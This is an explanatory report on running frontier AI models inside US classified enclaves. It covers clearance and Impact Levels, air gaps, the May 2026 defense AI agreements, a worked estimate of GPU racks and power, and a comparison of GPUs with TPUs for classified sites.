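# Running Frontier AI on GPUs and TPUs in Classified Government Systems

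## Classified enclaves, their levels, and the AI models entering them

A classified enclave is a set of computers and networks, inside one security boundary, that a government has approved for information up to a stated level of secrecy. Developers did not design the strongest commercial AI models, usually called frontier models, for enclaves. OpenAI, Google and their competitors run these models in large data centers that customers reach over the internet, and classified enclaves are not connected to the internet. To use a frontier model on classified information, a government therefore has to move the model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model) and the software around them into the enclave, and install enough specialized chips there to run the model.

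Most of the public record on AI in classified systems comes from the United States. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. The details are largely secret. The public sources are security rules, press releases, contract notices and news reports, some of which cite unnamed officials, and they conflict even on basic terms.

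### Levels of secrecy

The US government classifies information at three levels, according to the harm a leak could do. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The military uses two large networks for the upper levels, SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) for information up to Secret and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) for information up to Top Secret.

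A clearance at the right level is necessary but not sufficient to see a classified document. The holder must also need that particular document for a particular job, a rule called need-to-know. For the most sensitive material, the government adds compartments, each with its own list of admitted people. Sensitive compartmented information covers intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs cover matters such as secret weapons. An officer with a Top Secret clearance who is not on a compartment's list may not see its contents. An AI model on a Top Secret network therefore may not search all the documents there on behalf of every user.

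### Impact Levels, and the trouble with IL7

The Defense Department grades cloud services on a separate scale of Impact Levels (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets out the scale in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Level | What it may hold | How military users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
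| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personal or export-controlled data | NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet or another approved private circuit |

The numbering has gaps because DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 without renumbering the rest of the original six levels, as its *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) records.

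The largest step is from IL5 to IL6. At IL6, DISA requires the provider to dedicate the entire infrastructure to the service and keep it separate from everything else the provider runs. The equipment must also be in a facility approved for classified processing, according to the DISA text in STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024). Yet DISA expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud. The separation is expensive for AI because every chip that serves Secret users must already be inside the Secret cloud, so a company cannot use idle chips in its commercial data centers when Secret demand is high.

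Such clouds existed before the current push. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes Azure Government Secret, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart, a direct SIPRNet connection and a staff of cleared US citizens. Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025) lists Amazon's Secret Region at IL6 with a provisional authorization, DISA's approval of a cloud service for a given level. Impact levels apply only to services that one organization offers to another. They do not cover an agency that buys a rack of chips and runs it for its own use, though the agency still needs a security approval.

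IL7 is harder to define. The January 2025 guide stops at Secret. For missions above that level, DISA refers readers to other Defense Department policies and notes that the intelligence community offers approved clouds above Secret. DISA once drafted a section called "Beyond Level 6" but removed it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). The War Department nevertheless used the term IL7 in its May 2026 announcement without defining it.

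Journalists have described IL7 differently. Breaking Defense (2026) called it a "semi-official" term. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as the level for top secret and other highly sensitive information. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that IL6 and IL7 networks both stop at Secret. DW's reading is the least likely, since IL6 already reaches Secret and a seventh level would add little. The department's purchasing is also evidence against it. GovCon Wire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ* describes a September 2026 solicitation for clouds at every level up to Top Secret with compartmented information. IL7 therefore probably means Top Secret, but this is an inference, and a company can't learn from it what controls an IL7 system must have, whereas the controls for IL6 are public.

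### What an air gap is

In classified systems, an air gap means that there is no connection to the internet or to less secret networks, apart from a few controlled transfer points. An air-gapped system can still be a large network. SIPRNet, for example, links a great many computers at widely scattered sites, and they exchange data all day. One kind of transfer point is a cross domain solution, an approved device that inspects data and passes only what its rules allow. Another is a person who scans the contents of an approved disc or drive on one side and carries them to the other.

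Even the physical separation is partial, because classified traffic between sites commonly travels over lines that also carry other traffic. Approved encryption devices at each end keep the classified traffic separate.

The air gap removes connections that commercial customers use without noticing. The developer's engineers cannot log in remotely to fix faults, and they receive no usage data. Software that contacts its maker's server to confirm a license will fail. The model does not change until someone brings in a newer one.

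### Accelerators, and three kinds of work

A model produces text by multiplying very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly. An accelerator is a chip that performs thousands of these multiplications at once, with very fast memory beside it to supply the numbers. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium.

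How many accelerators a site needs, and how closely they must be connected, depends on what work it does. In training, the developer shows the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts every weight to improve its predictions. In inference, the finished model answers questions and its weights do not change. Fine-tuning falls between the two. The model is trained briefly on a smaller body of text, for instance to teach it a service's vocabulary.

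Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Suppose a model has one trillion weights. For inference, at one byte per weight, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. One Nvidia B200, a widely used GPU, has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least six. Operators would normally use a full server of eight, which leaves room for the working data of each conversation. Training the same model with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must also store the corrections and their running averages. That comes to 16,000 gigabytes, which would take more than eighty B200s just to store.

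Training needs far more accelerators for computation than for holding the model in memory. It takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token (a word or piece of a word) as inference, and a frontier model trains on trillions of tokens. Developers therefore use tens of thousands of accelerators or more, connected by a network fast enough for them to work as one machine for weeks or months.

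Unlike training, inference does not need all its chips to work as a single system. If one group of eight chips cannot keep up with demand, the operator can add a second group with its own copy of the weights, and the two groups hardly have to communicate. The memory needed for fine-tuning depends on the method. Adjusting every weight takes as much memory as training, though for far less time. Low-rank adaptation, a popular alternative, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which brings memory use much closer to that of inference.

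A classified site can thus leave the original training to the developer's own data centers and install hardware for inference, perhaps with some capacity for fine-tuning on documents that may not leave the site. Even this strains the available computing power. At a conference in September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said of computing power, "We don't have the capacity", and added that the whole industry had the same problem. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that Stanley wanted the department to match the size of each model to its task to reduce the cost of inference.

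### One question, from the workstation and back

Suppose an analyst wants a summary of last month's Secret reports on a foreign port. DISA's rules determine how the question travels over the network. The other steps described below assume the usual design of a commercial AI service, moved inside the enclave. Real systems will differ in detail.

The analyst sits at a workstation on SIPRNet, in a room approved for Secret work, and logs in with a smart card. The browser sends the question over the building's Secret local network to an encryptor, which scrambles it before it leaves the site. SIPRNet carries it to the cloud provider's facility, where a second encryptor decrypts it and it passes through a firewall into the enclave.

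An identity service then checks who the analyst is and which groups of documents they may open. An application server assembles the model's input from the question, any earlier conversation, standing instructions, and passages that a search engine has found among the Secret reports. The search engine must enforce need-to-know at this point by leaving out any passage the analyst may not read, because the model may repeat anything in its input to whoever asked, and no instruction reliably prevents that.

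The application server sends the whole text to an inference server, which splits it into tokens and groups it with other users' requests. The accelerators already have the weights in memory. They process the entire input together, then generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token they must read the weights the model is using, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The answer goes back to the application server, which can filter it and add a classification marking, and a log records the exchange for auditors. The answer then returns through the firewall, the encryptors and SIPRNet to the analyst's screen, perhaps a few seconds after the analyst sent the question.

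With an ordinary commercial service, the developer or its cloud partner supplies nearly every component beyond the customer's browser. A classified enclave needs a working copy of each one inside its boundary, including the identity service and the log.

### The agreements of May 2026

The War Department named eight partners: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. Anthropic's models had been the first on the Pentagon's classified systems, but the company was absent from the list because of a dispute over how the military may use those models.

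Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, develop proprietary models. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, works on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the clouds on which other companies' models run, and Nvidia supplies the GPUs. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, presented this mix as deliberate. According to DefenseScoop, he told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

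Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had a head start over the other companies. They have shared a $9 billion military cloud contract since December 2022, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Seeks New IT Partners to Support JWCC*. The Department of Defense used the contract to buy cloud computing at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. A developer without a classified cloud has to build one or place its model on someone else's.

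The eight companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" in IL6 and IL7 environments for "lawful operational use". The War Department published no prices, dates, model names or hardware quantities. It also named no chips, though press reports have described talks about TPUs for classified use. How far along each company was is unclear. Breaking Defense wrote that all eight companies' AI had approval for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet that some firms were still finalizing contract details. DefenseScoop asked whether all eight had full authorization and got no reply. The official wording, "will provide", is consistent with some companies not yet being fully authorized.

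Some models did reach classified systems within months. In September, Michael, an official with a stake in the change going well, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers. He said that work on the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the contractor Palantir, had moved "months ago", and that its users were comparing ChatGPT with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

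Less than two weeks later, another senior official, James Mazol, still described the wider rollout as a plan. According to Harper, he said "We're going to proliferate frontier models" and named SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programs as the destinations. The two statements are compatible, because a model can work inside one contractor's platform long before everyone on the network has a general assistant.

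Outsiders may find it harder to follow the next steps. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office recently became the Super Intelligence Office, and in November its redesigned public website listed only two officials, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

### GenAI.mil, the unclassified counterpart

Much of what the public hears about military AI concerns GenAI.mil, a separate system that the department opened in December 2025. It offers commercial models to service members, civilian staff and contractors for work up to IL5, which includes sensitive information but nothing classified. Google's Gemini was the first model available. ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

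The War Department counted 1.3 million people who had used the platform by May. In September Mazol put the figure at 1.7 million and estimated that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, had reported 1.5 million *daily* users in June, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's estimate and looks more like a count of everyone who had ever tried the platform. None of these figures measures classified use, and they may not suit planning for a Secret system because SIPRNet has different users doing different work.

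GenAI.mil is popular, but it does not match the commercial products. One official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official also complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or to an email inbox.

GenAI.mil also provides one of the few public measurements of the time from announcement to service. OpenAI announced the deployment on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported in June that the company expected to start in early July. The service opened on August 31, 203 days after the announcement, following what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. GenAI.mil has no air gap, but classified systems may not take longer, since Maven's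 users seem to have had ChatGPT first. A model can apparently reach users sooner through a platform that already has its hardware and approvals than through a new service.

### From a signature to a working model

Where no such platform exists, most of the work comes after the agreement is signed. Planners have to estimate how many people will use the model and how heavily, then work out how many accelerators and how much electricity that requires. They also have to choose the type of accelerator, which limits the models that will run well, and decide whether a cloud company, a contractor or the agency itself will own and operate the machines. The machines need a building accredited for the right classification level, with far more power and cooling than an ordinary server room.

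The system must then protect the secrecy of both the government's documents and the developer's weights. A named official has to accept the remaining risk in writing before real data enter. Engineers bring the weights and software across the air gap, check that nothing changed on the way, and test the model again on the enclave's hardware, where the chip and software versions may differ from the developer's. After that the analyst can ask about the port. By then the developer may well have released a better model, which engineers have to bring across the air gap in the same way. People with clearances also have to replace chips as they fail.

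## Estimating the chips and power a classified deployment needs

An agency cannot rent extra accelerators for an enclave during a busy week or rent out any surplus, so a good estimate matters more than it would for a commercial service. Yet planners have less data to base it on. No usage figures for SIPRNet or JWICS appear to be public, and Vincent's 90 percent figure for work moved off Anthropic's models is a share of an undisclosed total.

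Planners can start with assumptions about users and correct them with measurements from a pilot. The example here is a hypothetical enclave with 100,000 account holders. Its model has one trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte). The hardware is Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs connected closely enough to work as one machine. Nvidia already sells a newer rack, Vera Rubin, but the example uses the GB300 because outside measurements of it are available.

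### Memory for the model and its conversations

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, which is 1,000 gigabytes here. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 278 gigabytes of usable memory per GPU, so four GPUs can hold the model. The whole rack has about 20,000 gigabytes, which matches Nvidia's own figure, so one copy of the weights fills 5 percent of it.

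Each conversation also needs memory. The model computes a set of numbers for every token it reads and keeps them in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to reread the whole text before each new word. The cache's size per token is the number of layers, times the numbers kept per layer, times the bytes per number. A model with 100 layers that keeps 2,048 one-byte numbers in each would need about 205 kilobytes per token. Some recent designs compress the cache, and the example assumes 100 kilobytes per token. Developers of proprietary models seldom publish the cache size per token, so an agency would have to ask for it.

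On that assumption, a 9,000-token conversation takes 0.9 gigabytes, and a rack with one copy of the weights has room for about 21,000 such conversations. A 200,000-token conversation takes 20 gigabytes, so only about 950 fit. Contexts that long are common when a model works as an agent, because it carries out a task in many steps and keeps a record of each. Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, for instance, replays an hour of agents' programming work with contexts of about 200,000 tokens.

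### Tokens per second at the busiest time

Suppose one account holder in five uses the model during the busiest hour, and each sends six requests. This is probably high, because official estimates for GenAI.mil suggest that only about three users in ten work with AI nearly every day, and they do not all log in during the same hour.

The assumption gives 120,000 requests an hour, or about 33 a second. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input, mostly retrieved documents, and 1,000 tokens of answer, the enclave has to process an average of 300,000 tokens a second during that hour. Requests arrive in bunches, so the example adds a 50% margin, which brings the peak to 450,000 tokens a second.

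Planners need a measured speed to convert that into a number of chips, because chips in service run well below their theoretical maximum. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* covers an open model of the right size from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August 2026, each GPU in a GB300 rack processed 5,601 tokens a second, input and output together, while every user received 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The requests in that test also had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

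Kimi's speed in the test comes partly from using only a small part of its weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. A model that used all of its weights would run far more slowly. The example assumes a design similar to Kimi's. SemiAnalysis also ran Kimi at 4 bits per weight, while the example uses 8. The GB300's peak arithmetic speed at 8 bits is a third of its speed at 4, so the example divides the measured speed by three, to 1,867 tokens a second per chip. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because memory speed limits part of the work and 8-bit weights only double the amount of data to read.

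At that speed, the peak load takes about 240 GPUs, far more than memory alone would require. At the peak, 50 requests arrive each second and each takes about 20 seconds to answer, so roughly 1,000 are in progress at once. Their caches fill 900 gigabytes, and eight GPUs could hold both the caches and the model's weights.

### Racks, spares and kilowatts

Operators call each working copy of the model a replica. SemiAnalysis spreads large models of this kind across many of a rack's chips, so the example counts one rack as one replica. The example also includes a spare rack so that the enclave can handle its peak load while technicians repair another rack. A commercial provider could instead shift the load to a different data center.

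The rack's power comes from Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), which lists 132 to 140 kilowatts in operation.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion × 1 byte = 1,000 GB | Assumed model |
| Cache per token | 100 kB | Assumption |
| Account holders | 100,000 | Assumption |
| Requests in the busiest hour | 20% of holders × 6 = 120,000 | Assumption |
| Tokens per request | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | Assumption, matched to the SemiAnalysis test |
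| Average load in that hour | 300,000 tokens/s | Calculated |
| Margin for bursts | 50% | Assumption |
| Peak load | 450,000 tokens/s | Calculated |
| Speed per GPU | 5,601 ÷ 3 = 1,867 tokens/s | Measured at 4 bits; the division is an assumption |
| Speed per rack | 72 × 1,867 ≈ 134,000 tokens/s | Calculated |
| Racks for the peak | 3.35, rounded up to 4 | Calculated |
| Spare racks | 1 | Assumption |
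| Total | 5 racks, 360 GPUs | Calculated |
| Power | 660 to 700 kW | Calculated from Supermicro's figures |

SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip uses 2.12 kilowatts, including a share of the cooling. At that rate, the five racks would draw about 760 kilowatts. Neither figure includes the ordinary servers that handle search, storage, logins and logs.

The same firm estimates that a GB300 chip costs $2.31 an hour for a very large operator that owns it and $5.00 at retail. At those commercial rates, the 360 chips would cost between $7 million and $16 million a year. A classified deployment would cost more because it also needs an accredited building and cleared staff.

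### How far the estimate can move

If the model were stored at 4 bits, the measured speed would apply without adjustment. Two racks could then handle the peak load, and the enclave would need three racks including the spare, instead of five. The agency would have to check, using its own questions, that the compressed model still answered well enough.

Promising users very fast answers could multiply the number of chips a deployment needs. A server is efficient because it processes many users' requests together, but it has to process fewer at a time to send each user tokens quickly. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T*, a GB300 chip's throughput falls about thirteenfold, from 9,986 tokens a second to 771, as the speed for each user rises from 64 to 141 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis marks that chart as deprecated, and its totals do not agree with the firm's ranking, so planners should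 rely on it only for how steeply throughput falls.

Serving software matters almost as much as hardware. Nvidia ran its agent test on 24 GPUs, starting with a plain setup and adding one improvement at a time, such as sending a user's next request to the chips that already hold that conversation in memory. Together, the improvements roughly tripled throughput per GPU and sped up each user's answers. An enclave that runs last year's software because updates cross the air gap slowly may therefore need many more chips than a commercial site with the same load.

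The largest uncertainty is how people will use the model. Nvidia, which profits from high estimates, says that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. If every request in the example grew that much, the enclave would need 51 racks and about 7 megawatts, not counting spares. At that scale, planners also have to recheck memory, because 1,000 contexts of 200,000 tokens would fill an entire rack.

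The number of chips needed might grow less than the number of tokens, because an agent sends much of the same text at every step and a server can reuse the cache it has already computed. This probably helps explain why SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 8,047 tokens a second per GB300 chip for a newer Kimi model on agents' programming work, more than the older model reached on chat. A planner who combined throughput from one kind of work with demand from another would get the wrong answer. A few weeks of measurements from a pilot are more useful than any published benchmark.

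### Why separate enclaves need more chips

The example assumed one enclave, but the government has many. Secret and Top Secret each need their own copy of the model on their own accelerators, and some communities need separate systems within a level. In June 2026 Amazon introduced a Secret cloud for defense contractors, who get "their own physically and logically isolated environment". The same week, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, opened a separate cloud that it also built with Amazon. That cloud is for Secret/Restricted Data, a category for nuclear information. Idle chips in one of these systems cannot serve requests from another.

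A simple model can estimate the extra capacity that separation requires. Suppose there are *n* enclaves of equal size. Demand in each varies around its average with standard deviation *s*, and each enclave keeps spare capacity of *k* × *s* above its average demand. If demand followed a bell curve, a *k* of 2.3 would leave an enclave short about 1 percent of the time. Together, the enclaves keep *n* × *k* × *s* of spare capacity.

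Now suppose all the enclaves could share one pool of chips. If their demands are independent, one enclave's busy moments will often coincide with another's quiet ones. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to *n* × *s*². The standard deviation of total demand is therefore *s* × √*n*, and the pool needs a margin of only *k* × *s* × √*n*. Separate enclaves need a combined margin of *n* × *k* × *s*, which is √*n* times as large. Four separate enclaves need twice the margin of a shared pool, and nine need three times the margin.

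Splitting users among separate enclaves increases the total margin needed, but not the number of chips needed to serve average demand. In the worked example, one enclave had an average load of 300,000 tokens a second and a margin of 150,000, for a total capacity of 450,000. Splitting the same users evenly among four independent enclaves would double the total margin to 300,000 and raise the required capacity to 600,000, an increase of a third.

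Having to buy whole racks raises the total further. Each of the four enclaves would need 150,000 tokens a second, slightly more than one rack can supply, so each would need two racks plus a spare. Serving the same users and questions would then take twelve racks instead of five, and 1.7 megawatts instead of 0.7.

Smaller machines would recover some of the loss. The B300, a GPU of the same generation that comes in ordinary eight-chip servers, processed 3,504 tokens a second per chip in the SemiAnalysis test of Kimi K2.6, 37 percent fewer than the GB300. After the same division by three, each enclave would need 17 of these servers. Two spare servers would bring the total to 152 chips, compared with 216 in three racks. For a small enclave, buying close to the number of chips it needs can matter more than buying the most efficient chip, though the choice also depends on which models the enclave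 will run.

The calculation assumes that demand in each enclave is independent, but if a war breaks out, analysts on every network will have questions on the same morning. For four enclaves whose demands have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall in step, separate margins come to only 1.26 times the shared one. (For *n* enclaves, the ratio is the square root of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *r* is the correlation between any two of them.) At a correlation of 1 the penalty disappears, because no enclave has spare capacity when another needs it. The penalty can also grow if a crisis moves analysts from Secret to Top Secret work, because a shared pool could then reassign the capacity that Secret work no longer needs.

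An agency that sizes each enclave for a crisis thus loses little by keeping the enclaves separate. It still loses a great deal by isolating them from the commercial cloud, because the cloud's many unrelated customers don't get busier because of a war. The air gap also prevents those customers from using the agency's chips on ordinary days.

An enclave can partly remedy this by leaving less urgent work, such as translating or indexing a backlog of documents, for the night and by sending simple questions to a smaller model. Information may generally move from a lower classification level to a higher one, so a Top Secret enclave with idle chips could in principle answer questions from the Secret level. But each answer would have to come back down through a cross domain solution, where free text is hard to check.

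### Capacity installed and capacity promised

The clearest public sign of a shortage concerns Google. Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that can run without an internet connection, already had a Top Secret authorization when it was approved for Secret data in May 2025. Gemini was therefore formally available at both levels, but an unnamed source told The Information that the accredited boundary contained relatively little hardware for running classified work at scale. Tom's Hardware summarized that report in April 2026 in *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*. The Pentagon and Google were discussing more GPU racks in the short term and, separately, the first TPUs in a classified environment.

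DIGITIMES Asia's *Google reportedly in talks with Pentagon over classified use of Gemini* also described the capacity as limited, but it drew on the same report in The Information, so it is not independent confirmation. The account is still plausible, because an authorization covers a design and its security controls and does not require a particular number of chips. The account is little evidence of other providers' capacity. Amazon and Microsoft both run substantial classified workloads, according to Tom's Hardware. Google may also have added racks since it signed its agreement with the War Department in May.

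Amazon has announced the largest expansion. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would power 520,000 Rubin GPUs. It would power about 610,000 GB300s at 2.12 kilowatts each. Both figures are rough because Amazon also plans to install its own Trainium chips and some of the capacity is for scientific simulation.

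The total covers Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions as well as GovCloud, which is unclassified, and the announcement does not give a breakdown. If Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud each received a third, the classified regions would have about 350,000 Rubin GPUs in total, but GovCloud could easily receive more than a third because most government work is unclassified.

Progress on construction is hard to follow. Amazon gave no locations or detailed schedule when it announced the plan, as MeriTalk noted. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reports that Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public sector cloud business, still called the 1.3 gigawatts a "goal" in a speech on June 30, 2026. Neither that article nor Amazon's summary of the event mentions any groundbreaking. Work may have begun at undisclosed sites, but these accounts don't show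 that any of the new capacity was running by mid-2026.

In August 2026 Amazon and Nvidia announced a second plan, which is more specific about classification levels. They said they would build data centers with 100,000 GPUs for federal work at IL6 and above, which excludes GovCloud. At Nvidia's ratio those chips would draw 250 megawatts. The companies gave no delivery date. They also plan to install two million GPUs across Amazon's worldwide operations in 2027 and 2028, but did not say whether that total includes the government's chips. Nor did they say whether the 250 megawatts count toward the first plan's 1.3 gigawatts, so adding the two plans together could count the same machines twice.

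The 100,000-GPU system, if built, would be far larger than classified chat requires. Under the worked example's assumptions, and assuming the GPUs are GB300s, it would serve about 28 million account holders, many more than the number of people with US security clearances. If those users relied on agents that used 15 times as many tokens, the same chips would serve about 2.7 million before setting aside spares, which is much closer to the size of the cleared workforce. The order makes more sense if the government expects agents to do much of its classified work, or if it wants to train and fine-tune models on secret data as well as run them.

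Other suppliers are entering too. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centers accredited as SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities, rooms or buildings approved for the most restricted intelligence), according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). More suppliers mean more chips, but also more separate pools of them unless agencies can easily move work between companies' clouds. Amazon and Nvidia's plan has the same problem because its 100,000 GPUs will be divided between Secret and Top Secret, and the companies have not said how.

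## Choosing between GPUs and TPUs for a classified site

The worked example used Nvidia GPUs, but a planner could also consider Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs, which handle most of Gemini's training and inference in Google's own cloud. All of these chips can run frontier models, so the choice for a classified site depends largely on who can install them, get them approved and keep them running with no connection to the chip designer's data centers. Nvidia has sold GPUs to outside operators for decades. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026. No one has publicly confirmed that TPUs run in any US classified system.

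### The chips

A GPU is a general-purpose parallel processor. Nvidia's current data center GPUs contain more than a hundred small processors, each with ordinary arithmetic circuits and with tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. Programmers can run almost any parallel calculation on GPUs, and physicists and weather forecasters used them for years before ChatGPT appeared.

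A TPU is more specialized than a GPU. Its main component is a grid of thousands of multipliers. Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next, and the results accumulate on the way, so the chip doesn't have to return to memory after every step. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* recommends the chip for models dominated by matrix arithmetic, which include language models. A site that also wanted to run simulations or older analysis software on its accelerators would find GPUs more useful.

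For inference, the newest chips have similar amounts of memory. Google's TPU 8i, which it designed for serving models, has 288 gigabytes, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The GB300 in the worked example has 278 usable gigabytes. The 8i also has 384 megabytes of very fast memory on the chip itself, three times as much as its predecessor, and Google says this lets more of the key-value cache stay there. The benefit is limited on a busy server, because at the 100 kilobytes per token assumed earlier, one 9,000-token conversation takes 900 megabytes, more than the on-chip memory of two 8i chips.

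Google says the 8i delivers up to 80 percent more performance per dollar than Ironwood, its previous TPU. Because both chips are Google's, a planner can't use that figure to work out how many TPUs would replace the example's 360 GPUs. An agency would need to test its own model on both GPUs and TPUs.

### Links between chips, and the smallest useful unit

Chips that share one copy of a model exchange data constantly, and an ordinary network is too slow for this. On Google's air-gapped platform, a virtual machine can now send 32 gigabits (4 gigabytes) a second over the network. NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, gives each Blackwell GPU up to 1,800 gigabytes a second, counting both directions.

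NVLink connects the eight GPUs in a standard server, or all 72 in a GB300 rack. To connect more GPUs than that, operators use InfiniBand or Ethernet, which supercomputer centers and other data centers already run.

Google connects TPUs differently. In the TPU 8t, its training chip, the links form a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join, a shape called a torus. Data going to a distant chip passes through the chips in between. Because the edges join, the longest trip is half the grid's length in each direction. Gupta and Mugazambi give the example of 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, where the longest trip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

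Long network paths slow a mixture-of-experts model, because any chip may have to send a token to whichever chip holds the part of the model it needs. Google therefore adopted a layout called Boardfly for the 8i, which reduces the longest path to seven hops. Four chips form a tray, eight trays connected by copper cables form a group of 32 chips, and optical circuit switches join up to 36 groups into a pod with as many as 1,024 active chips. These switches redirect light from one fiber to another, so software can change which groups are connected.

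A small enclave would gain much less from Boardfly. In a torus of 64 chips, four on each side, the longest path between two chips is only 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 hops. Google designed the new layout for pods far larger than most classified sites would need for chat.

The smallest practical GPU system for a large model is one eight-chip server. With B300 chips, it has more than 2,000 gigabytes of memory, about twice the size of the example's model. Several manufacturers sell such servers, and an agency can buy just one.

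One tray of four 8i chips has 1,152 gigabytes of memory. The model would fit, but the remaining 152 gigabytes would hold only about 170 conversations of 9,000 tokens, so two trays would be a more sensible minimum. In November 2026, however, Google Cloud still listed the 8i as "coming soon". Ironwood was generally available. It has 192 gigabytes per chip, so the weights would need six chips, which means using two boards of four.

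Those are minimums for memory, and Google may not sell TPUs in such small amounts. Google's cloud rents out slices of a pod and lets other customers use the rest, but a classified site has to install whole machines for itself. Google does not appear to have published the smallest TPU system it will deliver. If the minimum were a full 8i pod, the site would receive nearly three times as many chips as in the five-rack example.

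### Host processors

Accelerators need an ordinary processor, called the host, to start programs, prepare data and handle the network. Most eight-GPU servers have Intel or AMD hosts. The GB300 rack uses Nvidia's Grace processor, which is based on the Arm design common in phones. Google's 8t and 8i TPUs use Google's own Arm processor, Axion.

The host matters to a security team because it runs the operating system, the monitoring software and most of the other security tools. Software for Intel and AMD processors does not run directly on Arm, so a team whose approved tools exist only for Intel and AMD would need Arm versions for a GB300 rack or for a TPU 8t or 8i. It would not need them for most eight-GPU servers or for the TPU 8tx, a version that Google offers to governments and regulated companies. The TPU 8tx has AMD hosts, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own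 Axion chips*.

### From the model to the chip

Developers write most models in PyTorch, an open-source framework from Meta. On a GPU, PyTorch uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which includes large libraries of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. CUDA runs on top of the driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU, and the firmware inside the GPU. Nvidia owns CUDA, but anyone can download it as a versioned package, so a site can carry it across an air gap like other software.

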